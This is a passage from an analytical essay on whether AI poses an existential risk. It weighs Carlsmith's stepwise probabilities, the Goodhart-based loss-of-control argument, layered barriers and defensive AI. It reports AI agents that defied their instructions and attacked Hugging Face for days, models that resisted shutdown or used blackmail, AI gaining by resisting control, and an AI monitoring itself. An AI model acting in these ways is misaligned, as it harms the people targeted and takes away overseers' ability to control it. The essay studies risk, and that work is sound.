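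These are good objections to the certainty in the book's title. Gradual progress doesn't guarantee that the fixes will carry over, since a model may behave well only while it predicts that it can't win. But it gives engineers many chances to find out, and Yudkowsky and Soares's argument holds only if nearly all of those chances fail. As the book's critics would expect, OpenAI learned a great deal from the Hugging Face attack, a failure that everyone survived. But the attack doesn't settle the matter, because OpenAI's agents were far too weak to test the book's main claim.

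Someone who finds the book overconfident might still support a halt. Bengio told Wiblin that even a 1 per cent chance of something going "really, really bad" is unacceptable to him, so his concern doesn't depend on the near-certainty that Yudkowsky and Soares claim.

### Multiplying the steps

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to make the argument easier to assess by dividing it into steps. His 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave each of six premises a probability, on the assumption that the ones before it were true:

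| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can affordably build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands strategy | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build aligned versions than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
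| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these give about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

The result is very sensitive to the inputs. Six premises at 90 per cent each would give 53 per cent, and six at 50 per cent would give less than 2. Soares objected that splitting an argument into many steps tends to make the total too low, because people don't raise the later probabilities enough to account for what they would have learned if the earlier steps had happened. For example, in a world where misaligned AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, existing safeguards have probably turned out to be poor. But splitting the argument also makes it harder to mistake evidence for an early step for evidence of the last one. The shutdown tests, the blackmail and the Hugging Face attack are evidence about whether AI is hard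 to align and whether it will seek power, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it could permanently defeat humanity.

### Does more optimisation make disaster the default?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, try to connect ordinary machine-learning errors to loss of control in one argument:

1. Training never produces a system that satisfies its objective perfectly, because data, computing power and the size of the model are all limited.
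2. The objective itself never captures everything its developers want.
3. If developers keep optimising, the difference between the measured score and what they want can grow until further optimisation does harm. This is a form of Goodhart's law, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure.
4. An AI that acts in the world also gains by staying in operation and resisting control, so the harm takes the form of a loss of control.

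Critics conclude that optimisation must be limited, because nobody can tell in advance where it becomes harmful. Developers could limit it by stopping training early or restricting the size of the model.

To illustrate the third step, suppose engineers choose among candidate robots by test score. Real quality ranges from 0 to 10, but one candidate in 1,000 has found a loophole that adds 30 points to its score and makes it useless in practice. If the engineers test 10 candidates, there is about a 1 per cent chance that one of them has the loophole. If they test 10,000, at least one almost certainly does, so testing more candidates makes it more likely that a useless robot will be chosen.

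Sienicki and Sienicki prove that if no candidate's score is ever more than 1 point away from its real quality, the candidate with the highest score is at most 2 points worse than the best one available. A robot of quality 8.1 might score 9.1 and narrowly beat a robot of quality 10 that scored 9, but the loss can't exceed 2 points however many candidates the engineers test. This helps only if the limit on the error holds for every candidate, including those nobody has tested, and if the measure of quality covers everything that matters for safety.

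The disagreement is therefore about extreme errors. Maier and colleagues cite mathematical results suggesting that optimisation stays useful when extreme values of real quality are more common than extreme errors, but can become harmful when extreme errors are more common. They argue that the harmful case is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI, because an objective meant to capture human preferences leaves so many things unconstrained.

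That is where their argument is weakest. The theorems cover particular families of probability distributions, and nobody knows which of them, if any, describes a real AI system. Maier and colleagues infer from this uncertainty that developers need a limit. That is a reasonable precaution, but not knowing where the danger begins isn't evidence that continued training will reach it. Developers who can't locate the danger also don't know where to set the limit. The fourth step has a problem that recurs throughout this debate, which is that resistance benefits an AI only when it gains more than it loses by resisting.

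### What would have to fail?

In an October 2026 analysis, Sienicki and Sienicki ask for separate evidence at every stage of the path to catastrophe, because evidence for one stage doesn't establish the next. For a sudden catastrophe, they describe a possible sequence in which AI starts something hazardous, it has real effects, these spread, people fail to stop them, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and recovery fails. Even a disaster that killed billions wouldn't be extinction, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why the survivors couldn't adapt.

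They also match the stages to barriers, as the Hugging Face attack illustrates. Alignment failed, since the agents did what their instructions ruled out. Evaluation failed to predict the attack, containment failed, and OpenAI's management didn't act on the warnings. But intervention succeeded, because Hugging Face locked the agents out and OpenAI stopped its tests. The attack didn't come close to testing society's ability to recover. That several barriers failed in a row gives reason to doubt that they are independent, but the attack is evidence only about the early part of the sequence.

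Sienicki and Sienicki divide the total risk like this:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

Q is the chance that, after a catastrophe, humanity avoids extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, and a permanent loss of control over the future. If a catastrophe has a 5 per cent chance and Q is 90 per cent, the first part is 5 per cent times 10 per cent, or 0.5 per cent.

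The other part covers a future in which people lose control without any dramatic event. They hand over one decision after another because AI makes better ones, until they have no realistic way to take control back. No machine has to resist or deceive anyone for this to happen. If it had a 1 per cent chance, it would make up two-thirds of the total in this example. Delegation alone doesn't count as losing control if people can still change the rules or replace the system.

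Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate any of these probabilities or predict that AI will eliminate humanity. They recommend several layers of protection, including limits on what an AI may do without permission and preparations for recovery, and LeCun could accept nearly all of this.

### Four ways to survive

According to Svarc's commentary *Defending Alignment*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne identify four "survival stories", or ways humanity might survive AI. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If extremely powerful AI does arrive, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable systems that would do so.

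Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. If each had a 50 per cent chance of failing given that the others had failed, the risk would be 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. If each had a 10 per cent chance, it would be 0.01 per cent. An optimist can therefore be unsure of each story, provided they don't all fail together. LeCun relies mainly on AI's goals and on human oversight, while Yudkowsky and Soares hope for a ban.

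Cappelen and colleagues see serious problems with all four stories. Svarc, who co-wrote the Predictor paper with Bengio, defends the one about AI's goals. He accepts that some AI systems may come into conflict with some people, but says the same is true of nation states, and nobody infers from this alone that states will destroy humanity. The argument for catastrophe also needs a mechanism that leads from conflict to destruction.

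Like Thorstad, Svarc thinks Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis doesn't establish that catastrophe is likely, because an AI could have reason to want some power without having reason to want ever more of it. Critics would have to show that, for a wide range of goals, seeking power is the AI's best option even when doing so destroys humanity. Svarc calls this claim much less plausible than Bostrom's thesis.

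Svarc also finds the evidence from training too weak for the conclusion. In one example that Cappelen and colleagues rely on, a model learned to ask at least one question before doing a sum, even when it already had all the numbers. That is a real case of goal misgeneralisation, but it gives little reason to think AI will want to destroy anyone. Svarc has a point, although he wrote before the Hugging Face attack, which is a more worrying example. He claims only that Cappelen and colleagues haven't given strong reasons to think AI's goals will be unsafe, not that he has shown they will be safe.

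### Could people or a defensive AI stop it?

LeCun argued in the 2019 debate that people could still defeat a machine that turned against them. He said that physics limits even the most intelligent machine, and that its size and needs make it vulnerable to attack, just as a virus can kill a person without being intelligent. He added that a second machine with similar computing power, built only to neutralise the first, would win because specialised machines beat general ones.

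He is right that intelligence doesn't make a machine invulnerable, since a data centre without electricity does nothing. But people have to know which machine to attack and be willing to lose it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that stopping one part of a distributed system may leave others running, and that an organisation may have the authority to shut a system down but no acceptable way to provide essential services without it. A hospital that runs on AI can't simply cut the power. Russell gives the similar example of Facebook's platform, which had no defences against a physical attack but was never realistically going to face one.

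Specialised programs often beat general ones at a fixed task such as chess, but fighting a rogue AI isn't a fixed task, because the opponent can choose where and how to act. The defender also has to notice the attack, and no amount of extra computing power helps a defender that isn't watching. OpenAI's agents had been attacking Hugging Face for days before OpenAI found out.

Bengio's 2019 objection to using one network to judge another applies here too, because a rogue machine could exploit whatever the defender fails to recognise. He has since argued that attack can be easier than defence. For example, someone could prepare a dangerous virus in secret and release it, while a vaccine takes months to develop and distribute.

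A defensive AI needs an objective too. If engineers told it to neutralise rogue machines, it would have the same reason as the coffee robot to avoid being switched off while any rogue machine remained, and it would need enough power to defeat a very capable opponent. Bengio's guardrail would have a narrower role. It would only estimate how likely an action is to cause harm, and code that people can check would block the action. That makes the guardrail safer to trust, but it protects only the systems whose owners install it.

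Companies may not wait for a defender they can trust. Wiblin thinks they will most likely automate AI research and feel reassured because "We got the AI to monitor itself, and it didn't flag anything."
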